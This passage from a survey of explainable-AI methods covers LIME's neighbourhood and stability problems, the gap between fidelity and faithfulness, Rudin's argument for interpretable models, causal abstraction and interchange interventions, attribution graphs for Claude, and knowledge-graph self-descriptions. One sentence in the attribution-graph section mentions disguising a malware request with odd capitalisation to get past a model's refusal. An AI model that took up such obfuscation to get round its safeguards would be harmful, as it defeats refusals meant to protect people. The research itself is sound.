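Raising $x$ appears to lower the output when the line is fitted over a narrow neighbourhood, to raise it when the neighbourhood is wide, and to have no effect at a width of about 0.58. All three lines are calculated correctly. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.375, and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 6. The right width depends on the size of the change the user has in mind, but the usual bar chart of coefficients shows neither the width nor $R^2$. Ribeiro and colleagues did suggest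 estimating how well the surrogate fits and telling the user.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider LIME's default width too wide to count as local. The default is $\tfrac34\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features, which exceeds 1 for any table with at least two features. For a wine dataset with 13 features, it is 2.7. When LIME imitated a neural network's predicted probabilities on these data, its typical error was 0.50 at the default width and 0.06 at a width of 0.1.

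Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg published the first theoretical analysis of LIME in 2020. They found that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient, so LIME detects features that matter. They also found that poorly chosen settings can make it miss important ones.

Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju proved in 2022 that no surrogate is good for every neighbourhood, a result called a no-free-lunch theorem. The cubic function $x^3 - x$ shows why it holds. Between −2 and 2, every straight line misses the cubic by at least 2 somewhere. The line $2x$ achieves this minimum, while the line $-x$, which is nearly perfect around 0, misses by 8 at $x = 2$. However well a line fits in one neighbourhood, there is therefore another that includes a point where it is off by 2 or more. The general theorem covers any class of simple models. It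 matters for Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as well as LIME, because Han and colleagues showed that these methods can also be written as local approximations that differ in their neighbourhood and their measure of error.

LIME can use a narrow neighbourhood to avoid the distant baseline that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem relies on, but its explanation then holds only for small changes to the input.

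### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME usually draws its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gave an early warning about the sources of uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

Sampling error can change the sign of the slope estimated for the cubic function. At a width of $s = 0.6$, the correct slope is 0.08, but the estimate from $N$ samples has a standard error of about $6.5\,s^2/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 samples the standard error is 0.23, so more than a third of runs would give a negative slope. With 5,000 samples, fewer than one run in a hundred would. More queries can therefore fix this instability, but they can't determine which width to use.

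In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on neural networks for eight real tabular datasets and compared the lists of coefficients. Linear LIME averaged between 0.98 and 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction.

In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a little noise to the input and compared the five most important features in LIME's explanations before and after. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. LIME averaged 0.88 over 18 combinations of dataset and model, but only 0.31 for one neural network that classifies types of forest cover. Two lists of five that share only two features score 0.25. Some of this change may be accurate, since the network itself may respond differently to the two inputs.

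A stable explanation can also fit the model poorly. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's tests on California housing data, linear LIME scored 0.999 for stability but had an $R^2$ of only 0.30, so repeated runs would have produced practically the same poor approximation.

### Matching outputs and describing the process

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's on a chosen set of inputs. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the model's output. Many papers use the two words interchangeably. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, call a surrogate "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input being explained, which is fidelity as defined here.

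A simpler model can match the original's output on every input and still compute it differently. The bank's two possible programs, for example, always give the same output, but one adds four terms and the other multiplies two brackets. An engineer who mistook one for the other would be wrong about the steps.

A surrogate with high average fidelity can still be wrong about a given case. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a surrogate with local fidelity can fail globally, while global fidelity would imply local fidelity. That implication holds only if the surrogate matches the model exactly on all inputs. A global surrogate that agrees with a bank's program on 95% of applicants could disagree with it on every applicant in a group that makes up 5% of the total.

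Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, tested explanations of models whose logic they knew. For each of three credit datasets, they trained a model made of if-then rules that refuses any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. They obtained LIME explanations in the same if-then form and applied these as rules to new cases. The explanations wrongly predicted refusal for 19.78% of the applicants the model would have accepted on one dataset, 15.71% on another and 3.33% on the third.

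This is a harsh test, because LIME's weights hold only near one applicant and aren't meant as a rule for anyone else. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they forced LIME into the comparison. Still, the figures show what can happen if a customer reads "income below 5,000 and savings below 1,000" as the bank's rule and passes it on to a friend.

Their own method had no such errors, but its standard for faithfulness is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. Zhong and colleagues would accept "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" as a faithful explanation for a 19-year-old, since the model refuses everyone who fits that description. They allow extra conditions so that a lender can explain refusals without revealing its whole model. But the model never uses age, and the 19-year-old may wrongly conclude that she only has to wait two years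 to be approved.

### What newer surrogates improve

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LIME. Most alter how it samples or replace its linear model with a more flexible one. The gains in fidelity can be large, but they are harder to compare than they appear from the averages.

Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, draws every sample from the chosen neighbourhood instead of sampling widely and then down-weighting distant points. It also fits a surrogate made of connected linear pieces. Its error, averaged over five datasets, three types of model and six widths, was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON is an earlier method that samples the same way but fits a linear surrogate, so a good part of the gain over LIME comes from the sampling alone.

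One of their results casts doubt on the size of that gain. At the default width, LIME's typical error when imitating a neural network on breast cancer data was 0.985, although the network's outputs are probabilities. A surrogate that always output 0.5 could not be off by more than 0.5. A least-squares fit can be a constant if nothing else fits better, so LIME's line can't have had an error this large on its own samples. The test conditions must have differed from those under which LIME fitted its line, but they matched the sampling that HF-LIME and LEMON use.

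Khadka and colleagues focus on the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the model classifies differently. Their method, ABLE, starts from points near the input and makes small changes to each until the model's decision flips. It then changes the flipped point until the decision flips back. ABLE fits its surrogate to the resulting pairs of points, which have one point on each side of the boundary. ABLE's best version had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME.

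However, Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's had a radius of only 0.2. For the cubic function, widening the neighbourhood from 0.1 to 1 lowers the $R^2$ of an ordinary line fit from 0.999 to 0.40. Khadka and colleagues also found that ABLE's fidelity fell as they enlarged its neighbourhood. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the pairs and how much from fitting a smaller neighbourhood, which is easier.

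Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace the line with a neural decision tree, which is a decision tree with gradual splits that training can adjust. The tree had a higher $R^2$ than linear LIME on seven of the eight datasets, with 0.96 against 0.30 on the California data. On the eighth, about house prices in Ames, Iowa, the line did better, with 0.87 against 0.71. The tree's flexibility also made its explanations less stable. For images of handwritten digits, agreement between runs fell from 0.98 to 0.82. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that such variation increases the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that doesn't help a user who receives one explanation and can't tell whether it is the best.

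Another criticism of LIME is that it relies on unrealistic cases. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, imagine a bank that turns down a 24-year-old who left education after high school. LIME attributes the refusal to her education, partly on the basis of altered copies of her record, such as one of a 24-year-old with a doctorate. Their method, CALIME, first infers a causal graph of the features from data, so that when it changes a copy's age, it also changes the level of education to match.

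This is another form of the earlier dispute about marginal and conditional expectations. If education changes only when age does, the copies contain less information about how the model uses each field separately. The graph's accuracy also depends on the method that inferred it, which assumes there are no hidden common causes. Cinquini and Guidotti report that CALIME is more stable than LIME. In Khadka and colleagues' tests, CALIME was the least stable method, with an average of 0.44, although its fidelity was higher than LIME's.

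All these fidelity scores measure how well a surrogate predicts the model's outputs, not whether it uses the same features as the model or combines them in the same way.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Some researchers conclude that people should stop explaining complicated models and replace them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for this. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

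- A surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any surrogate that people actually need must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
- Users don't know which inputs those are, so they can't rely on the explanation of any particular decision.
- Even a surrogate that predicts almost every output correctly may use different features from the original.
- For data with meaningful features, such as income or the number of previous arrests, an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
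- Organisations that make high-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin's main example of a surrogate with the wrong features is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. Its formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may well depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

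For example, suppose a program assigns a risk of 1 to anyone with a previous offence and 0 to everyone else. In the data, every member of group A has one previous offence. Half of group B have none, and half have two.

| Person | Offences | Program's risk | Surrogate's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ = 1 |
| Group B, no offences | 0 | 0 | ½ × 0 = 0 |
| Group B, two offences | 2 | 1 | ½ × 2 = 1 |

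The surrogate's score is half the number of offences, plus ½ for members of group A. It reproduces every score in the data exactly, but half of each group A member's score appears to come from belonging to the group, even though the program never reads that field. A straight line can't represent the jump between zero offences and one, so the surrogate uses group membership to compensate.

Someone who could run the program would discover the mistake immediately by changing a person's group from A to B, which lowers the surrogate's risk from 1 to ½ but leaves the program's at 1. ProPublica had only the scores, so it couldn't run this test. Its model could still describe how scores differ between groups, which matters if the law forbids decisions that track race. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A surrogate can also make the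 opposite error and omit a feature the model uses, and people can deliberately construct surrogates that hide what a model relies on.

### Whether approximation is a fault

One reply to Rudin is that all science approximates. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, yet engineers use it every day. It still explains something about how a gas behaves, even though it isn't a complete description of the gas.

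The reply refutes the claim that any imperfect surrogate is useless. But engineers know when the gas law fails, for example at high pressure, and roughly by how much. Users would know this about a LIME explanation too if it came with its width and error. They could rely on the approximation "Raising $x$ by up to 0.1 lowers the output almost in proportion", but not on "$x$ has a negative effect", which omits the range and the error.

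Rudin also moves too quickly from incorrect explanations to distrust of the model. If a surrogate disagrees with a black box in a tenth of cases, users have reason to doubt the surrogate. Whether they should trust the black box depends on how often its predictions are right, which they can measure separately.

An explanation also doesn't have to be a complete copy of the model to be true. "This program never reads the group field" is true of the invented program, though it leaves out nearly everything else about it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful without being the whole model, but a partial description may be all that a user needs. Under the conditions that researchers study as causal abstraction, a simpler model can be right about causes while omitting most of the detail.

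The comparison with science doesn't justify a surrogate that uses the wrong features. The gas law uses quantities that determine the pressure, whereas the surrogate with the group term includes one that has no effect on the program's output. Its error on the data is zero, so reporting the error wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

The other reply is that simple models predict less well. Knab and colleagues write that such models may lack the predictive power of neural networks, and Khadka and colleagues write that these models struggle with complex relationships among many features. Both statements come from surveys of earlier work, not from new measurements.

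Rudin's counterexample is a model that a program called CORELS learned from data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

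COMPAS uses over 130 items of information, and its rates of correct and false alarms in the same county are similar. The length of the questionnaire also leads to mistakes. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of 130-item forms contain at least one error.

The result shows that COMPAS gains little from its secrecy or length, but the result is weaker evidence about machine learning in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. A simple model could therefore match COMPAS and still do worse than the best available black box. But Rudin also cites other studies in which complicated and simple learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read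 the models helped her team find errors in the data, and the most accurate predictors they eventually built were simple.

When a linear surrogate has a low fidelity score, the network's function is complicated near that input. A different, simpler function might still predict the outcome just as well as the network, so the low score is not evidence that simple models must predict worse. Researchers have to test separately how well a simple model imitates the network and how well it predicts the outcome.

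Her claim is limited to data with meaningful features. She grants that deep learning brought major gains on images, where a single pixel means nothing. But she thinks researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also grants that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build. The CORELS rules show exactly how age affects the prediction, but not whether age causes anyone to reoffend.

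Rudin proposes two rules that would settle, case by case, whether a black box is more accurate than an interpretable model. The stricter rule would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A court or hospital could then see how much accuracy, if any, it gains by using a model it can't interpret.

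## When a simpler model gives the causes of the original's behaviour

A simple model can agree with a complicated one to different degrees. In order of strictness, there are three standards it can meet:

- Observed inputs: the two models give the same output for every case in the data.
- Altered inputs: they still agree when someone enters combinations of values that never occur in the data.
- Altered parts: they still agree when someone overwrites an internal quantity in one model and the corresponding quantity in the other.

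Suppose a small neural network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One internal unit computes $x + y$, and the output unit adds $z$. In all the recorded cases, $z$ happens to equal $x$. The table compares the network with three simple models of it. The first column of outputs is for a recorded case and the second is for an altered one. The last is for the altered case with the intermediate sum replaced by its value from a run on (4, 5, 7).

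| | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3), sum replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| $2x + y$ | 4 | 4 | no such sum |
| $y + z$ first, then add $x$ | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| $x + y$ first, then add $z$ | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The model $2x + y$ predicts the output for further cases of the recorded kind, but someone who relied on it would wrongly think that changing $z$ has no effect. The model that starts with $y + z$ correctly predicts the effect of every change to the inputs but gets the intermediate steps wrong. Only the model that starts with $x + y$ meets all three standards. LIME's fidelity scores are based on altered inputs near one case, so they provide no evidence about the effects of altering the original's internal parts.

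### Swapping a part between two runs

The replacement in the last column is an interchange intervention. It takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, here (1, 2, 3). The internal unit holds 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and record what the unit holds, which is 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the unit with 9 before the output unit reads it. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
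4. Make the same swap in the simple model and compare. A model that adds $x$ and $y$ first also gives 12. A model that adds $y$ and $z$ first has an intermediate sum of 12 on the source input, so it gives 1 + 12 = 13.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result of an interchange intervention as the model's output for the base input when the chosen variables are set to the values they take on the source input. Because those values come from a real run, the intervention never sets a variable to a value that no input would produce.

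One swap may not be enough to tell the two models apart, since both predict 12 when the source is (4, 5, 6). If all the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the model that starts with $y + z$ correctly predicts 6.7% of swaps. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share to measure how closely a simple model matches a network's causal structure. When the only possible outputs are yes and no, a wrong model can score about 50%.

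Interchange interventions can also be used to train networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* starts with a simple causal model and trains a network to have a matching internal structure, instead of searching a finished network for such a model.

### Leaving out detail without getting the causes wrong

The general relation behind these tests is causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in several versions in 2019. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state its core for a detailed model $\mathcal{L}$ and a simple model $\mathcal{H}$:

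$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the detailed model, and Run gives the values of all variables when the computation has finished. The map $\tau$ translates states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The equation holds if intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the simple model with it.

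*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where in the detailed model each variable of the simpler model is located. A constructive abstraction shows this by assigning each variable its own group of units, with no unit in two groups, and a rule for reading the variable's value from its group. Some units may belong to no group.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. The simple model checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. The network has two units for the first pair:

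$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

If the inputs are equal, both units hold 0. Otherwise one of them holds 1. So the simple model's variable "first pair equal" is true exactly when the two units hold the same value. The network distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1) and the simple model doesn't, but nothing later in the network depends on the difference. The simple model also leaves out four of the network's eight internal units, yet it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a part that it does include.

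A causal abstraction can also leave out everything that happens between a network's input and output. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that a set of input-output pairs is a causal abstraction of a network, with the input and the output as its only variables. A surrogate that is a causal abstraction therefore gives information about the network's internal steps only if the surrogate has internal variables.

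### Whether any network matches any algorithm

In the adding network, a single unit held the partial sum. Real networks often spread a concept over many units, and a single unit can respond to several concepts. Early analyses such as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) relied on variables having their own units. A later method, distributed alignment search, applies a reversible function to all the activations in a layer, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and then reverses the function. Training adjusts the function so that as many swaps as possible have the effect the simple model predicts.

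Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this function can be anything, every algorithm for a task passes the test for every network that performs the task, which makes the test uninformative. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that some activations in each layer lead to each output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. They consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though some can fail.

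Roughly, the result holds because an unrestricted function can arrange the coordinates so that both inputs can be recovered from a mixture of two runs. It can then convert the mixture into whatever activations produce the answer that the algorithm predicts. The function therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, with almost no contribution from the network.

Their experiments show that training can find such functions. In one task, a language model is given a text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. With a flexible function, the swaps matched the algorithm 100% of the time in untrained language models with random weights. In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, linear functions found the algorithm's variables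 easily in the early layers of a trained network but not in the third. With flexible functions, this difference disappeared, so even the conclusion about where the network stores a variable depended on the choice of function.

The result revives an old problem in philosophy. According to Geiger and colleagues, early theories held that a physical system carries out a computation if someone can map the system's states to the computation's states. Critics objected that such mappings are too easy to find. Requiring the mapping to respect interventions was meant to exclude trivial mappings, but the theorem shows that this alone isn't enough.

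One reply is that a good mapping should work on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The mapping for the names task failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names absent from its training data. Geiger and colleagues also argue that researchers should study these questions together with generalisation and prediction. But the new cases have to differ enough from the old ones, because the flexible mappings did work on ordinary test data, including for untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues leave open why.

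Another reply is to allow only linear functions. In the names task, the accuracy of these functions rose during training roughly as the language model's own ability did, as one would hope. However, the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found concepts stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit that they can't justify this formally.

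Linear functions can also mislead. Suppose another adding network has two internal units,

$$h_1 = x + y + z, \qquad h_2 = x + y - z,$$

and its output is simply $h_1$. Nothing reads $h_2$, and the network never computes a partial sum. Yet half of $h_1 + h_2$ equals $x + y$, and half of $h_1 - h_2$ equals $z$. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the units hold 6 and 0, and on the source input (4, 5, 7) they hold 16 and 2. Taking $x + y = 9$ from the source and $z = 3$ from the base, and converting back, sets $h_1$ to 12. The output is 12, as the model that starts with $x + y$ predicts, and the same happens for every pair of inputs. If the idle unit held $x - y - z$ instead, the same procedure would confirm the model that starts with $y + z$. Overwriting the idle unit alone exposes the mistake, because the output doesn't change.

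*Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, linear functions can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In a test on grammatical agreement, the more flexible linear functions could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Less flexible functions failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks, so the paper recommends using the more flexible ones and checking each apparent causal path.

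A perfect score is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing if the same kind of function scores poorly on an untrained copy of the network and well on unfamiliar inputs, and if the parts it swaps affect the output. Even then, several mappings can connect the same network and simple model, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so two teams could agree on the algorithm but disagree about where the network carries it out.

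### Learning a causal graph from a model's predictions

Interchange interventions test a simple model that someone has already proposed. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, instead infer such a model from data. Its variables are the black box's prediction and features that people can understand, such as the shape of a bird's wing. People have labelled these features in every picture, but the black box receives only the pixels.

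Sani and colleagues give the labels and the predictions to FCI, an algorithm that infers causal graphs from patterns of statistical independence. Unlike many such algorithms, it allows for hidden common causes. The user has to tell it only that the prediction doesn't affect what is in the picture. FCI can then connect a feature to the prediction in several ways:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | the feature is a cause of the prediction |
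| feature ↔ prediction | a hidden common cause affects both |
| feature ○→ prediction | the feature is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |

In a simulation, Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles. The outcome depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely. A neural network learned to predict the outcome with 81% accuracy. The researchers then withheld the labels for circles. FCI still identified vertical bars as a possible cause and correctly connected rectangles to the prediction through a hidden common cause. A surrogate fitted to the same labels would have given rectangles some weight, because they help predict the output when circles are unlabelled.

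Another experiment used a network that sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. Across 50 resampled datasets with 26 labelled features, FCI most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as causes or possible causes. LIME and SHAP highlighted pixels on the bird's body. Neither could separate the shape of a wing from its pattern, because both occupy the same pixels.

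A test on chest X-rays is less convincing. For a network that detects pneumonia, FCI identified three lung conditions as likely causes of the prediction. But the features were findings from patients' reports, and the 119 images without pneumonia were chosen from patients whose reports listed no findings. Any common finding would therefore correlate with a prediction of pneumonia if the network was reasonably accurate, whether or not the network detected that finding.

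The graphs describe what would happen if inputs were altered, but they are inferred only from observed inputs. Nobody changed a bird's wing in a photograph to see whether the network's answer changed. Sani and colleagues mention a study of a commercial program for detecting skin cancer in which researchers could make such a comparison, because they had the same images with and without violet highlighting. Where people can edit the inputs realistically, this is better evidence than an inferred graph, which is more useful for features that are hard to edit separately. Sani and colleagues describe their graph as an intentionally coarse approximation and hope that it captures some of the network's inner workings. However, their method uses no data from units inside the network, so it can't show that the network meets the standard for altered parts.

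### Attribution graphs for language models

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tried to build a readable model by replacing some of the original's internal parts. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons, which process it. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the blocks of neurons with a substitute trained to imitate them. The substitute has millions of internal features, few of which are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name.

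The largest substitute for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. With the substitute in place, the most likely next token (a word or part of one) matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because it included only prompts for which the original's prediction was right but less than 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the substitute model's error back in at every layer and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

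In the corrected model, the influence of an internal feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. This has the same form as $\beta_i x_i$, a feature's contribution in a linear model with a baseline of zero. An attribution graph shows these influences from the words of the prompt to the output. Since the full graph is too large to read, a program removes about nine tenths of its nodes, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

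For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows parallel paths. One combines the final digits 6 and 9 into a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the total. Together they give 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in the original language model, and it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last place would give 92. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

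They also tested the graphs on 20 prompts by suppressing every feature in the graph and measuring the effect on later ones. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. In another test, they disturbed the corrected model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions.

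Some of the successful interventions are weaker evidence than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a direct link between two features is almost certain to pass the test, because the link is calculated from the same fixed weights that the intervention acts through. The informative test is whether effects further along the path appear as predicted. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero was often too weak to change the output, so they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. The interventions support the broad outline of a path better than they support the individual links.

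Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation out of the graph. When one prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the language model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows how the model copied the letter of the right answer but not how it identified 1945 as correct. The substitute's errors can hide even more. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd capital letters, almost all the nodes for the disguised words were unexplained errors, so nobody could trace the model's refusal back to those words.

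Making the graph more readable can change the causes it shows. In a per-layer version of the substitute, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" activates a chain of Copenhagen features that reinforce one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merges them into features of the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original also contains such a chain, the shorter graph misrepresents how the original works. They add that even a substitute with no error on its training data could have learned a different mechanism from the original's and could fail on unfamiliar inputs.

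Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of language models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Outside researchers can now build a graph for one of these models and test the graph's links by intervening on the model itself.

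## Knowledge graphs and other structured self-descriptions of AI systems

Anthropic computes attribution graphs for language models from the trained network. People can also write a description of a system themselves and store it in a form that a program can search, usually a knowledge graph, which records facts as labelled links between entities. Such a description can include facts that no calculation on the network would reveal, such as the system's purpose and which records its developers trained it on.

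### Graphs about a subject and graphs about a system

*CausalKG* (Jaimini and Sheth, 2022) describes a widely used format for knowledge graphs, in which every fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (aspirin, treats, headache). An ontology defines the kinds of entity and the relations that can hold between them. For instance, it can specify that only a drug or a procedure can treat something. A query is a pattern with a gap, so (?, treats, headache) returns everything the graph lists as a treatment for headaches. Longer queries chain several patterns together.

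Most research on knowledge graphs for explanation uses graphs like this one, about the system's subject matter. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) requires such systems, by definition, to include a representation of the field in which people use them. The paper also lists questions a doctor might ask about a recommended treatment. A medical graph can help answer a question about the biological basis of the recommendation, but explaining what steps the system took to reach it requires a record of the system itself.

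A justification for a model's output is easy to confuse with an explanation of how the model produced it. Suppose a neural network recommends a drug based on which hospital the patient attends. A medical knowledge graph could still supply a sound biological reason for giving the drug, although biology played no part in the recommendation.

### Eight links about a loan

The small graph below describes the bank from the earlier sections and its refusal of the applicant who earns 2,000 euros and repays 300.

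| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| decision 17 | has outcome | refusal |
| decision 17 | made by | model version 3 |
| decision 17 | used input | income of 2,000 euros |
| decision 17 | used input | repayments of 300 euros |
| decision 17 | applied rule | "lend at 55 or more" |
| model version 3 | trained on | repayment records, 2020 to 2024 |
| model version 3 | has goal | predict who will fail to repay |
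| "lend at 55 or more" | has goal | limit losses from default |

The question "What was used?" becomes the query (decision 17, used input, ?), which returns the two entries from her form. Answering "What for?" requires following two links, from the decision to the lending rule it applied, and from the rule to its goal of limiting losses. An attribution method can't give this answer, because the goal is neither an input nor a property of the function $f$.

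The graph has no answer to "What if her income were higher?" Adding the link (income, raises, score) would show that her score would rise, but not whether it would reach 55. Adding a single number to the link wouldn't settle this either, because the effect of income depends on debt.

The link has to contain the whole formula for the loan decision. A program can then work out that the applicant would get the loan with any income entry of about 3,154 euros or more. If she is asking about her actual income, the graph also needs the equation that determines people's debts. With that equation, about 2,854 euros is enough. The graph then contains a structural causal model, and the program finds the answer by running the model's equations instead of searching the graph's links.

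Database researchers have proposed ways to ask causal questions of graphs. *What If* (2024) sketches queries for each of Pearl's three levels of causation in GQL, a standard query language for graphs, and presents this as a vision. *CSQL* (2026), which turns documents into databases of causal claims, handles what-if questions about a concept by removing every causal link that leads out of it and listing the influences that disappear. In a database built from a newspaper article about walking on two legs, one of the removed links led to energy efficiency.

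Deleting the links out of a variable differs from Pearl's intervention, which cuts the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it because those carry its effect. Deleting the links out of "income" would confirm that the score depends on income, but it wouldn't show how much income she needs.

### Tasks, methods and knowledge

Ashok Goel's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology describes software agents in a format called Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK). *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (Goel, Sikka and colleagues, 2022) defines its three parts. Tasks are the agent's goals, with their inputs and outputs. Methods are the procedures for reaching those goals, and each method breaks its task into smaller tasks with their own methods. Knowledge is the information and vocabulary the procedures use. For the bank, the task would be to decide on an application,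 the method would be to calculate a score and compare it with 55, and the knowledge would include a definition of "repayments".

Goel and colleagues applied the format to Skillsync, a program that matches college courses to companies that want to retrain their staff. They compiled 41 terms and a hierarchy of ten tasks and put them in the database of AskJill, a question-answering program. If a user types "What is an alignment score?", a classifier trained on example questions labels the question as a request for a definition, and a set of rules turns it into a database query. AskJill then replies with the stored definition, which is that the score represents how well a training plan covers the company's objectives. If the user asks the reason for completing a training request, the classifier labels the question as one about a goal, and the program looks up the goal of that task.

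AskJill correctly answered all 1,511 questions in its own training data, but this is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. In a trial, seven users asked 219 questions, 106 of them distinct, and AskJill answered 200 correctly (91%). Of the 19 questions it failed, ten were off-topic, such as one about the weather, eight used names that no longer appeared on Skillsync's screens, and one contained a serious language error.

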